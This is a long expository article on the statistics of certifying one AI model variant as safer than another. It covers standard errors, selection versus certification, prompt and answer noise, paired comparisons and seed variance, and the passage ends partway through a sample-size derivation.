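# How many evaluation runs it takes to certify one AI model variant as safer than another

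## What it means to certify one variant as safer

To certify one AI model variant as safer than another is to state that it behaves unsafely less often, with a known limit on the chance that the statement is wrong. To test this, the developer gives each variant many prompts or scenarios and counts the unsafe responses. The count depends partly on chance. A variant that misbehaves 4% of the time will not misbehave exactly 40 times in every 1,000, so two equally safe variants usually get different scores, and the less safe of two variants sometimes gets the better score. The developer therefore needs to know how many responses to collect before a difference in score is good evidence of a difference in behaviour.

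### Five variants and 10,000 runs

A developer has a model in service, A, and four candidates to replace it: B, C, D and E. They may differ in their weights, system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message), sampling settings or filters. A *variant* is one fully specified combination of these. A *run* is one response, or one whole episode if the model works as an agent. A judge, who may be a person or another model, scores each run as safe or unsafe. A variant's *violation rate*, p, is the probability that one of its runs is scored unsafe. The *gap* between two variants is the true difference in their violation rates.

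The developer can pay for 10,000 runs and splits them evenly at first. The developer does not know the true rates shown in the table.

| Variant | True violation rate | Expected violations in 2,000 runs | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (current model) | 4% | 80 | 0.44 points |
| B | 2% | 40 | 0.31 points |
| C | 3% | 60 | 0.38 points |
| D | 4% | 80 | 0.44 points |
| E | 6% | 120 | 0.53 points |

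The *standard error* is the typical size of the luck in a score: how much the score would vary if the developer repeated the whole test many times. For a rate that comes from n independent runs it equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For A that is the square root of 0.04 × 0.96 / 2,000, about 0.0044, or 0.44 percentage points. Roughly 95% of repetitions give a score within two standard errors of the truth, so A will usually score somewhere between 3.1% and 4.9%. (The formula assumes a newly drawn prompt for every run. Repeated runs on the same prompts behave differently.)

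The difference between two scores includes the sampling error of both. For A and D, which are equally safe, the standard error of the difference is 0.62 points, so their scores will differ by about half a point on average by chance alone. A true gap of 0.2 points could not be distinguished from that noise. More runs reduce the noise slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Halving A's standard error would take four times as many runs, or 8,000 for A alone, which is most of the developer's budget.

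Some published safety work uses far fewer runs than this. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents, uses about 30 for each combination of model and set-up. With 30 runs, A's standard error would be 3.6 points, nearly as large as its violation rate, and A would have a 29% chance of showing no violations. That study mostly compares average safety scores, for which 30 runs can be more informative than they are for counts of uncommon violations. But a developer would learn very little about variants like these five from a pass-or-fail test with 30 runs each.

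A test's *error level*, α, is the highest chance of a false claim that the tester will accept, often 5%. Its *power* is the chance that it confirms a real difference. Suppose the developer declares a candidate safer than A only if its score is lower by at least 1.645 standard errors of the difference, the usual threshold for α = 5%. With 2,000 runs each, that threshold is about one point. D, which is no safer than A, then has a 5% chance of being wrongly certified. B, which is safer than A by two points, has a 98% chance of being certified, while C, which is safer by one point, has a chance of only about 53%.

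### Picking a winner is cheaper than proving it

*Certification* means claiming that a specific variant is safer and giving an upper bound on the chance that the claim is wrong. It differs from *selection*, which means picking the variant that looks best after the evaluation runs end. People confuse the two because the same table of scores seems to be enough for both.

If all five variants had a true violation rate of exactly 4%, one of them would still score lowest by chance, and the developer would pick it. That choice would do no harm, since no other variant would have been better, but being picked is no evidence that a variant is safer than the others.

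Cancer researchers have made this distinction for decades. *Simon’s Randomized Phase II Design*, a Chinese University of Hong Kong page that cites a 1985 paper by Simon, Wittes and Ellenberg, gives an example with three schedules for a drug. The response rate is 35% on the best schedule and 20% on the other two. With 44 patients on each schedule, researchers have a 90% chance of picking the best. An ordinary two-arm test of the same 15-point difference, with a 5% error level and 90% power, needs about 150 patients per arm. The first design needs fewer patients because it doesn't have to prove that the chosen schedule is better. Researchers use such designs to decide which treatment goes into a larger trial, and statisticians have long warned that the "winner" is often no better than its rivals.

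An evaluation run usually costs less than enrolling a patient in a clinical trial, but the sample-size arithmetic is the same. A developer who wants to choose among five variants and also certify the choice needs enough runs for both tasks.

### What the certificate could claim

The strongest claim available in the running case is that B is the best of the five variants. To support it, the tester must distinguish B from its closest rival, C, and their rates differ by only one percentage point. If the developer adds a sixth variant with a rate of 1.9%, B is no longer the best, even though B has not changed.

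The claim "B is safer than A" is less demanding, because the gap is two points and it does not matter how B compares with C. More than one candidate can be certified as safer than A, including C. This claim also bears most directly on whether to replace a model already in service. A developer who confuses B with C ends up with a violation rate one point higher than necessary, but replacing A with E makes the product worse than it was.

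The claim "B's violation rate is below 3%" involves no other variant, so every run can go to B. Only a claim of this kind addresses whether a variant is safe enough to use, since a variant can be the best of five or slightly better than its predecessor and still be unsafe. For rare and grave harms, the limit may have to be so low that the tester expects to see no violations.

Some statistical procedures both choose among candidates and compare them with what is already in place. *Selecting the best population in comparison with a control* (2000) describes one that picks the candidate with the best results if it beats the control and otherwise keeps the control. If the control really is better than every candidate, the procedure keeps it with at least a chosen probability, and a separate requirement governs the choice of a candidate. This is sensible for a developer, who can set a stricter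 requirement for not replacing A without cause than for finding the best replacement.

### Measuring the quality of a selection

The traditional measure is the *probability of correct selection*, the chance that the variant picked has the lowest true rate. If several variants tie for lowest, picking any of them counts as correct. This probability is the share of correct picks we would expect if the whole test were repeated many times with the true rates held fixed. Bayesian methods instead give the probability that the pick is right given the data already collected, starting from assumptions about which rates were plausible beforehand. In the running example, with 2,000 runs per variant, the probability of correct selection is about 98%. Nearly all the remaining 2% is the chance that C happens to score lower than B.

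A correct-or-incorrect measure treats all mistakes alike. It counts picking variant E the same as picking a variant with a rate of 2.1% when the best has 2%. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) object to it for this reason in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*. Two other measures account for how close the chosen variant's rate is to the best. Let $p_{\min}$ be the lowest true rate in the set, $p_{\text{sel}}$ the true rate of the variant picked, and δ a tolerance that the tester chooses.

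- Probability of good selection: the chance that $p_{\text{sel}} < p_{\min} + \delta$. Any variant within δ of the best will do.
- Expected opportunity cost: the average of $p_{\text{sel}} - p_{\min}$. A correct pick costs nothing, and a wrong one costs as much as the gap.

Branke, Chick and Schmidt (2005), in *New Developments in Ranking and Selection*, describe correct selection and opportunity cost as averages of two different losses. For correct selection, the loss is 1 for any wrong pick and 0 otherwise. For opportunity cost, the loss is the shortfall. Chick (2003), in *Expected Opportunity Cost Guarantees and Indifference Zone Selection Procedures*, argued that the shortfall may make more sense in business decisions, and the same seems true of safety. In the running case, the expected opportunity cost is about 0.02 points, or two extra unsafe responses in every 10,000, which a developer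 can weigh against other considerations.

*Guarantees on the Probability of Good Selection* (Eckman and Henderson, 2018) connects the measures with an inequality: the probability of good selection is at least 1 minus the expected opportunity cost divided by δ. With δ at 1 point, the running case gives 1 − 0.02/1, or 98%. The bound is almost exact here because C is exactly one point behind B and so just fails to count as good. If δ is 1.5 points, C counts as good and the true probability of good selection rises above 99.9%, but the bound is only about 98.6%. Eckman and Henderson call the bound "quite loose", which is true for most sets of rates.

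Neither measure fully describes the developer's risk. A 95% probability of good selection puts no limit on how bad the choice can be in the other 5% of cases, when the procedure may even pick E. Expected opportunity cost includes those losses but averages them with the many cases with no loss, so an average of 0.02 points could reflect frequent small losses or rare large ones.

### Why close rates defeat any promise, and what δ does about it

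No procedure with a fixed number of runs can pick the best variant with 95% probability for every possible set of rates.

Suppose that in the running case C's true rate were 1.9% instead of 3%, making C the best by a tenth of a point. With 2,000 runs each, B would look better than C about 41% of the time. The developer would need nearly 160,000 runs of each to bring that chance down to the 2% of the original case. At a gap of a hundredth of a point, the number would be about a hundred times larger, and it keeps growing without limit as the gap shrinks. So for any number of runs the developer fixes in advance, some pair of rates is so close that the choice between them is practically a coin toss. *On The Asymptotic Efficiency of Selection Procedures for Independent Gaussian Populations* (2017) therefore starts from the premise that nobody can control the probability of correct selection without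 a further assumption.

Hong, Fan and Luo (2021) explain the same obstacle through hypothesis tests in *Review on Ranking and Selection*. The chance that the tester declares "C beats B" must be at most 5% if C's true rate is even slightly higher (worse) than B's, and at least 95% if it is even slightly lower. But this chance changes smoothly with the true rates, so it cannot jump from 5% to 95% at the point where C's rate crosses B's.

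Robert Bechhofer solved this problem in 1954. He asked the tester to name a *smallest difference that matters*, δ, and required the high probability of a correct selection only when the best option leads all the others by at least δ. The curve can then climb gradually between −δ and δ. More runs make it steeper, so a smaller δ requires more runs. Given δ and the required probability, Bechhofer could calculate the number of observations needed before the experiment began. δ is called the indifference-zone parameter because a tester is supposedly indifferent between two variants that differ by less than δ.

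Eckman and Henderson (2018), in *Fixed-Confidence, Fixed-Tolerance Guarantees for Selection-of-the-Best Procedures*, point out that Bechhofer's guarantee, read literally, applies only when the leader is at least δ ahead. If B leads C by half a point and δ is one point, the guarantee does not rule out even a bad choice such as E. The tester cannot check whether the guarantee applies, since the rates are unknown, and with many variants a close second is likely. The tester may then choose a very small δ to make the guarantee more likely to apply, and run more evaluations to reach a precision nobody needed.

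Their remedy is to guarantee good selection instead: for *any* set of rates, the pick lies within δ of the best with probability at least 1 − α, so δ is now a true tolerance. This guarantee is strictly stronger than Bechhofer's, as Eckman and Henderson prove with a contrived procedure. It picks the best-looking variant when that variant is clearly ahead, but when the top two look close, it picks at random from the others. This procedure satisfies Bechhofer's requirement but not the stronger one. Statisticians have proved that many ordinary procedures satisfy both. In 1962, Fabian's *On Multiple Decision Methods for Ranking Population Means* showed that the conclusion from Bechhofer's method could be strengthened without lowering the probability of a correct decision. A developer can therefore usually have the stronger guarantee without extra runs, but should check that it has been proved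 for the procedure they use.

Fan, Hong and Nelson (2016) designed a procedure that picks the unique best option with a chosen probability and doesn't require the tester to set δ. This is consistent with the argument above because the procedure has no fixed limit on the number of runs. The closer the top two options are, the longer the test takes, so a developer with only 10,000 runs can't be sure of finishing it.

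Certification avoids part of the difficulty because the tester can decline to make a claim. A test of "B is safer than A" can keep the chance of a false certificate at 5% however close the two rates are. But as the gap shrinks towards zero, the test loses power. Its chance of confirming the gap also falls towards 5%, and it usually ends without a certificate. The tester therefore still needs δ, but uses it here to specify the gap the test should be able to detect.

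### Fix the error, fix the budget, or price both

A tester can set the task in different ways, and the choice decides what a sensible number of runs even means.

Hong and colleagues sort the field's procedures into two groups, *fixed precision* and *fixed budget*. Under fixed precision, the tester states the acceptable error and uses as few runs as will achieve it. The number of runs may depend on the results. Under a fixed budget, the tester starts with a set number of runs, allocates them to make the error as small as possible, and accepts whatever error is left. In simple cases, such as when every option has the same known amount of noise, the tester can easily convert between the two because Bechhofer's calculation ties each number of runs to one error level.

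Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, compare the two settings mathematically. In both, for small error levels, the number of runs grows with the logarithm of 1/α, and earlier results that they review have it growing roughly with 1/gap². Confidence is therefore cheap and closeness is expensive. By this rule, cutting the error level from 5% to 0.5% multiplies the runs by about 1.8, while halving the gap multiplies them by 4. (Readers who go to this literature should know that its δ is usually the error level. The tolerance goes by ε.)

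The running case does not fit either description neatly, because the developer has a fixed budget and also wants a certificate at a fixed error level. With both fixed, the developer cannot also guarantee power, and must accept in advance that 10,000 runs may end without certifying any variant.

Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, argue that the usual division into problems with a fixed error level and problems with a fixed budget overlooks another formulation, in which neither is fixed. The tester puts a price on each run and on choosing the worse variant, then minimizes the expected total cost. Suppose that a run costs 1 dollar, that the chosen variant will answer a million requests, and that the developer counts each unsafe answer as a loss of 10 dollars. Choosing C instead of B then means 10,000 extra unsafe answers, or a loss of 100,000 dollars.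 With n runs of each variant, the expected total in dollars is 2n plus 100,000 times the chance that C looks better than B. This total is lowest at about 2,200 runs of each, where the chance of the wrong choice is 1.7%. If a run costs 1 cent, the best number rises to about 6,200 and the chance of error falls to 0.02%. The error level α therefore follows from the prices, which appeals to Chick and colleagues, who ask why it should be the same whether an observation costs a fraction of a cent or 100,000 dollars.

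The example uses the true rates of B and C, which a real tester doesn't know. The tester has to average over plausible rates or plan for an assumed gap. The dollar cost of an unsafe answer is also much less certain than the cost of a run. A developer might be able to defend a figure for rude or unhelpful replies. For help with a serious crime, most people would rather argue about an acceptable rate than about dollars per incident, so fixed precision is the more honest way to set the task.

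### From fertilizer to language models

The problem first arose in agriculture and medicine, and Milton and Rizvi give the examples of crop yields under different fertilizers and the success rates of drugs. The standard analysis tested whether all the options had the same mean. If they did not, the experimenter learned only that *some* difference existed, not which option was best. Fu and Henderson (2017), in *History of Seeking Better Solutions, aka Simulation Optimization*, trace dissatisfaction with this approach to a 1949 paper by Edward Paulson. Bechhofer in 1954 and Shanti Gupta in 1956 supplied the first methods with provable guarantees. Bechhofer's method picks a single winner, while Gupta's returns a subset that probably contains the best option and may be large if the data are poor. The field became known as *ranking and selection*.

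Field and clinical trials were slow, so experimenters collected their data in a few large batches. With computer simulation, an engineer comparing factory layouts or inventory policies could generate one more observation in moments and use it to decide what to simulate next. Richard Conway pointed out as early as 1963 that Bechhofer's work could be used in simulation, but Fu and Henderson describe a long delay before wide adoption, partly because the early procedures could handle only about ten options with a reasonable amount of computing. In the mid-1990s Chun-Hung Chen introduced *optimal computing budget allocation*, which gives up a strict guarantee and concentrates a fixed number of runs where they help the final choice most.

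Computer scientists came to the same question through the *multi-armed bandit*, a problem named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In its classic form, every pull counts because the player wants to earn as much as possible while learning. That suits a trial on seriously ill patients, where each person who gets the worse treatment is a loss. Bubeck and colleagues contrast it with testing a cosmetic cream, where a company tries several formulas first and only the one it finally sells matters. They use *simple regret* for the amount by which that final choice falls short of the best option, which is again opportunity cost. Safety runs in a closed test environment resemble the cream tests. An unsafe response there harms no user, so the tester can use runs on a bad variant whenever that improves the decision.

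This version of the bandit problem became known as *best-arm identification*. Researchers in this field and in ranking and selection both trace their work to Bechhofer, but Fu and Henderson found little exchange between them. Ranking and selection researchers still usually assume that observations follow a bell curve with unknown spread, whereas bandit researchers often assume only that observations lie between fixed limits. If each run scores 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe, the scores always lie between fixed limits, but only their averages over many runs approximately follow a bell curve.

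Recent work applies best-arm identification to language models, treating each model as an arm. In *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026) adaptively choose which model to run on which benchmark question, and build confidence intervals that remain valid under that choice. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) treat human evaluation of machine translation as best-arm identification with a fixed budget. In simulations on large-scale translation data, they got better rankings among the leading models by moving annotators' effort away from the weak ones. Both groups measure quality on a benchmark rather than violations, but a developer dividing 10,000 runs among five variants faces much the same problem.

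## Designing the runs so that noise is small

The standard errors given so far assume a newly drawn prompt for every run, but testers usually have a limited stock of prompts. They put each one to the model several times and often include several wordings of the same request. With the same 2,000 runs per variant, one arrangement can give a standard error twice as large as another.

### Prompt noise and answer noise

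*Prompt noise* comes from which prompts the tester happened to draw, since a batch with harder prompts gives a worse score. *Answer noise* comes from randomness in the model's output. The same model may refuse a request once and comply the next time.

Let q be the probability that the current model, A, answers a particular prompt unsafely. It differs from prompt to prompt, and its average is A's violation rate, p. The prompt variance is the variance of q across prompts. The answer variance is the average of q(1 − q), which is how much a single answer varies once the prompt is fixed. Together they always add up to p(1 − p), the quantity behind the earlier standard errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies this split to tests of language models. If the tester draws M prompts at random and collects K independent answers to each, then

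$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{V_{\text{prompt}} + V_{\text{answer}}/K}{M}$$

More answers per prompt shrink only the answer term, while more prompts shrink both.

Suppose that A never misbehaves on 90% of prompts and misbehaves 40% of the time on the other 10%. Its violation rate is still 4%. The prompt variance is 0.1 × 0.4² − 0.04² = 0.0144, and the answer variance is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.024. With 2,000 prompts and one answer to each, the standard error of A's score is 0.44 points, as before. With 200 prompts and ten answers to each, it is 0.92 points. Even an unlimited number of answers to those 200 prompts would reduce it only to 0.85 points.

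The same holds for any prompt variance above zero. For a fixed total of T = MK runs, the formula becomes $(K V_{\text{prompt}} + V_{\text{answer}})/T$, which is lowest when K = 1. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) gives this derivation for the case where new prompts are freely available. A tester with enough prompts should use each one once.

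### How many answers to collect per prompt

Prompts are seldom free. Someone has to write each one and check that a safe model ought to refuse it, and a test of an agent may need a whole simulated office or code repository. Let a new prompt cost $c_{\text{prompt}}$ and an answer, including the judge's work, cost $c_{\text{answer}}$. The test then costs $M(c_{\text{prompt}} + K c_{\text{answer}})$. Doubling M halves the variance and doubles the cost, so the best K is the one that makes variance times cost as small as possible:

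$$\left(V_{\text{prompt}} + \frac{V_{\text{answer}}}{K}\right)\left(c_{\text{prompt}} + K c_{\text{answer}}\right)$$

Multiplied out, this has two terms that depend on K. One, $K V_{\text{prompt}} c_{\text{answer}}$, grows with K, and the other, $V_{\text{answer}} c_{\text{prompt}}/K$, shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{answer}}}{V_{\text{prompt}}} \times \frac{c_{\text{prompt}}}{c_{\text{answer}}}}$$

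For A, the best number of answers per prompt is about four if a new prompt costs as much as ten answers, and about 13 if it costs as much as a hundred. If prompts are free, the formula gives zero, so the tester collects the minimum of one.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) applies this calculation to a coding benchmark where differences between problems were much larger than differences between answers to the same problem. Collecting five answers per problem is optimal there only if a new problem costs about 88 times as much as an answer. Misjudging the cost of a problem widens the interval only slightly. A tester who collects five answers gets an interval 9% wider than the best available for the same money if problems cost a tenth of what the tester assumed, and 1.3% wider if they cost ten times as much.

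That paper gives another reason to collect at least two answers per prompt. With only one, a tester can calculate the total variance but can't tell how much of it is prompt noise. A small pilot with several answers per prompt supplies the numbers the formula needs.

Official guidance recommends repeated trials but doesn't set their number. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK and the US, recommends several trials per item, a power analysis to set the number of items, and reporting standard errors or intervals. It lets the evaluator's budget determine the number of trials. It excludes refusal tests and tests of how a model tends to behave, so it is not a standard for the tests a developer would run here. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*,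 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, invited comments on the institute's draft guide until 31 March 2026. According to Executive Gov, a trade news site, the draft asks evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop*, on the UK AI Security Institute's site, describes a tool that repeats items only while their scores remain uncertain.

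Miller advises against lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the model's output is, to remove answer noise, unless the lower temperature is the thing under study. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions with probabilities of being right spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, each probability becomes 0 or 1, and the question-to-question variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average. If A refuses 60% of the time on its difficult prompts, it might refuse every time at temperature zero, and a product that misbehaves on 4% of requests would get a perfect score.

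### Running both variants on the same prompts

In a *paired comparison* the tester gives both variants the same prompts and analyses the difference in score prompt by prompt. If X and Y are the two scores on a prompt, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(X - Y) = \operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Y) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(X, Y)$$

The covariance is positive when the prompts that are difficult for one variant are also difficult for the other. A sample with unusually many difficult prompts then makes both scores worse, and much of that effect cancels in the difference. If each variant is run on separate prompts, the covariance is zero and the effect does not cancel. Miller expects scores to be positively correlated even across unrelated models, and calls the resulting reduction in noise "free".

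Suppose that candidate B misbehaves 20% of the time on the difficult prompts where A misbehaves, and never on the others. With one answer per prompt, the variances of the two scores are 0.0384 and 0.0196, and the covariance is 0.0072. Pairing lowers the variance of the difference from 0.058 to 0.0436, about the same reduction the developer would get from a third more runs without pairing.

| Design (2,000 runs per variant) | Standard error of A's score | Of the difference A − B, separate prompts | Of the difference A − B, same prompts |
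|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 prompts × 1 answer | 0.44 points | 0.54 points | 0.47 points |
| 1,000 prompts × 2 answers | 0.51 points | 0.62 points | 0.49 points |
| 400 prompts × 5 answers | 0.69 points | 0.81 points | 0.54 points |
| 200 prompts × 10 answers | 0.92 points | 1.05 points | 0.62 points |

With pairing, one answer per prompt is still best, but repeating prompts loses far less precision than it does without pairing. Repeats reduce only answer noise, which is most of what remains after pairing has removed most of the prompt noise. A developer with only 200 good prompts therefore gains much more from pairing than one with 2,000. Pairing also reduces the number of prompts to write, because all five variants use the same set.

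To get this benefit, the tester must keep the score of every run, because the covariance cannot be calculated from two overall percentages. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tests four models on 200 prompts, with eight answers from each model to each prompt. To estimate uncertainty, it resamples the prompts and keeps all the models' answers to each prompt together, which preserves the covariance that would be lost by resampling each model separately.

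In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured both kinds of noise across more than 100,000 pairs of models. One example uses a model that solves about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Separate, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
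| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Averaging or pairing alone reduces the smallest detectable difference by less than a third, while using both cuts it to between a fifth and a third of its original size. This follows from Wang's main finding that answer noise is usually larger than prompt noise in paired comparisons. The imbalance was greatest between closely related models. For two models trained from the same starting checkpoint (a saved set of weights) and tested on software repairs, the standard error from prompts was about a sixth of that from answers. A developer's variants often share a starting checkpoint in this way.

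On one coding test, answer noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and prompt noise at 0.2, while total noise stayed about the same, much as Miller's example would suggest. Wang also warns that in a pilot, the variance of the prompt averages still contains a share of answer noise, $V_{\text{answer}}/K$, which the tester must subtract. In a check with five answers per question, estimates without this correction were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

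All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers. The algebra also applies to safety tests, but the size of the reduction in variance may differ. Wang's rule of thumb is that pairing roughly halves the variance, whereas in the example of A and B it reduces the variance by a quarter. When violation rates are 2–4%, both variants answer most prompts safely, and pairing helps only to the extent that both fail on the same prompts. If A had the same 4% chance of misbehaving on every prompt, there would be no prompt noise for pairing to remove.

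Some variants allow closer pairing. Suppose B is A plus a filter that blocks half of the unsafe finished responses and no safe ones. The tester can generate A's responses once and score them with and without the filter. This halves the number of responses to generate and cancels answer noise too, so the standard error of the difference with 2,000 prompts falls from 0.47 to 0.31 points.

### Paraphrases count for less than new prompts

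Testers often stretch a small collection of requests by rewording or translating them. Five wordings of a request for help with a burglary are not five independent prompts, because a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest. If the prompts come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between two scores from the same group, the variance of the average is larger than for independent prompts by a factor called the *design effect*:

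$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

If A answers 400 requests once in each of five wordings and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 2,000 runs are equivalent to about 909 independent ones. The standard error of A's score rises from 0.44 to 0.65 points. The same formula applies to repeats of an identical prompt. Two of A's answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.0144/0.0384 = 0.375, so five answers to each of 400 prompts give a design effect of 2.5 and the standard error of 0.69 points in the earlier table. If rewording takes almost no effort, a reworded prompt is therefore a slightly better use of a run than a repeated one.

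Using Anthropic's models, Miller measured how much grouped questions increase the standard error. On a mathematics test that puts the same questions in several languages, the correct standard error was 1.9 times the one calculated as if every question were independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it was three times as large, which means a design effect of about nine. The remedy is to treat the group as the unit by averaging the scores within each group or using Miller's clustered formula, and to draw whole groups when taking a subset. In a paired comparison, the same applies to the differences between variants.

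### How unstable refusals are

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model answered every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each answer as refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests got answers with different labels.

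Larsen also found that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of all 20 answers for 92.5% of requests. When the temperature was fixed and single answers were compared with the majority of five, agreement fell from 98.7% at temperature 0 to 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen concludes that testers need several answers per prompt, at least three in most settings.

That conclusion is sound for a tester who wants to label each prompt correctly, but not for one who wants the violation rate. With one answer per prompt, the average score is right in the long run, and errors on individual prompts largely cancel. Majority labels can distort the measured rate, so the developer should average the scores instead. If A misbehaves 40% of the time on its difficult prompts, a majority vote over many answers labels all those prompts safe, and A's measured violation rate falls from 4% to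 zero.

Some of the instability also came from scoring. When Larsen reduced the three labels to two, the average share of unstable requests fell from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial help counted as unsafe, or to 11.4% if it counted as safe. The judge also sometimes gave identical text different labels. The study included no large models and tested only direct requests, without attempts to trick the model.

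*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) used fewer prompts and many more answers. A calibration test sampled one small model, Gemma 3N E4B, 100 times per prompt at each temperature. The failure rate was 5.5% at temperature zero and 7.6% at temperature 1. The main comparison added GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and used about 225 prompts from AIR-BENCH, a benchmark built on risk categories in laws and company policies. Each model was sampled 100 times per prompt at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

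A model's output can vary between runs even at temperature zero. Larsen gives the more direct evidence: at that setting, Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same text five times for 73% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 18%. Broadwater reports that further failures appeared at temperature zero as answers accumulated. The failure rate alone would not show randomness, since a model that always failed on the same 5.5% of prompts would produce the same figure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns that output varies at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider batches requests.

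Tests with three or fewer answers per prompt miss some prompts that fail only occasionally, and Broadwater argues that such tests underestimate risk. But if answers are independent, as Broadwater assumes, the average failure rate from three answers is not systematically too low. Additional answers increase the number of prompts with at least one failure. Broadwater also counts incoherent answers as failures, so the rates are not pure violation rates. With three answers per prompt at temperature zero, 82% of the combinations of model and prompt showed no failure, and a small group of prompts accounted for most of the failures. This suggests that prompt noise is large in safety tests of this kind, which makes new prompts more useful than repeats and increases the value of pairing.

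### These prompts, or all prompts like them

The calculations so far treat the prompts as a sample from a larger population. If a tester instead wants to know how a variant behaves on a fixed list, such as requests that a regulator has published and requires every model to refuse, there is no prompt noise. For A, with 200 representative prompts and ten answers to each, the standard error is 0.35 points for a claim about those 200 prompts and 0.92 points for a claim about all prompts like them.

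NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider set of questions they represent. Two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second. The usual formula, which divides the spread of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, suits generalized accuracy but gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy. NIST also fits statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question. In its evaluation of 22 models, these gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but they require more assumptions.

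A developer deciding whether to replace A cares about requests that users haven't sent yet, so the certificate should cover the population of requests and include prompt noise. Running a fixed list of prompts more times will make the interval for that list very narrow, but it won't make the claim about the population more certain.

### This checkpoint, or the training method

Training involves chance too. The *random seed* determines, for example, the order of the training examples, so two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce different checkpoints. A certificate for B covers the checkpoint that the developer tested. To claim that B's *training method* makes models safer than A's, the developer needs several training runs with each method, because the difference between a single pair of checkpoints may come only from their seeds.

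Suppose the violation rate of each method's checkpoints varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of one percentage point. With one checkpoint per method, the standard error of the difference between methods is at least 1.4 points, even if the developer collects a million answers from each checkpoint. Training five checkpoints per method, each with a different seed, would lower that minimum to 0.63 points.

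Measured variation can be much larger than this. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on harmless instruction data, five times for each combination of model and dataset, changing only the seed. They gave each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, one seed produced a model that fulfilled 73% of the requests and another produced one that fulfilled 82%. Part of that gap is answer noise, because the models' answers were sampled randomly, but the scores also varied between seeds at temperature zero.

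*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar problem in a capability test of a fine-tuned 35-billion-parameter model. Accuracy varied more between seeds than between any of the data or training changes tested. Confirming the largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 training runs per method, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. The language of the model's reasoning stayed the same across three seeds, but the share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%, so seed variation in accuracy is a poor guide to seed variation in a violation rate.

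Safety effects can be much larger than this noise. *DACE* (2026) compares its safety-training method with a rival on one 7-billion-parameter model, using three seeds for each method. The main safety margins were ten to a hundred times the spread between seeds, but the paper treats the two methods' ranking on harmless requests and instruction following as noise. *HARC* (2026) reports that the conclusions about its own method held over three seeds, but it ran the competing methods with only one. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the results follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the measured value to about six times it.

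*SHARD* (2026) uses a common substitute for training every model several times, which was too expensive. It keeps one trained version of each model fixed and samples five answers per prompt. The results hardly changed, which suggests that answer noise did not produce the reported effects. The paper states that this does not replace retraining with several seeds. In the running case, a certificate for B is enough for the developer to deploy that checkpoint. If the developer later retrains B with the same recipe, the new checkpoint is a new variant and needs its own test.

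## How many runs a comparison of two variants needs

The developer can use the formula for the standard error of a difference to calculate how many runs a comparison needs. The number depends on the two violation rates, the error level and the power. With a conventional error level and power, telling a violation rate of 4% from one of 2% takes about 1,140 runs of each variant, and telling 4% from 3% takes about 5,300.

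### Deriving the formula

Suppose the developer runs A and B n times each, with a new prompt every time, and subtracts B's score from A's. If the true rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the difference has standard error

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

If A and B are equally safe, the measured difference between them varies around zero by chance, so the developer announces a difference only when it exceeds $z_\alpha$ standard errors in either direction. For a two-sided 5% level, $z_\alpha$ is 1.96, which gives a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring each variant.

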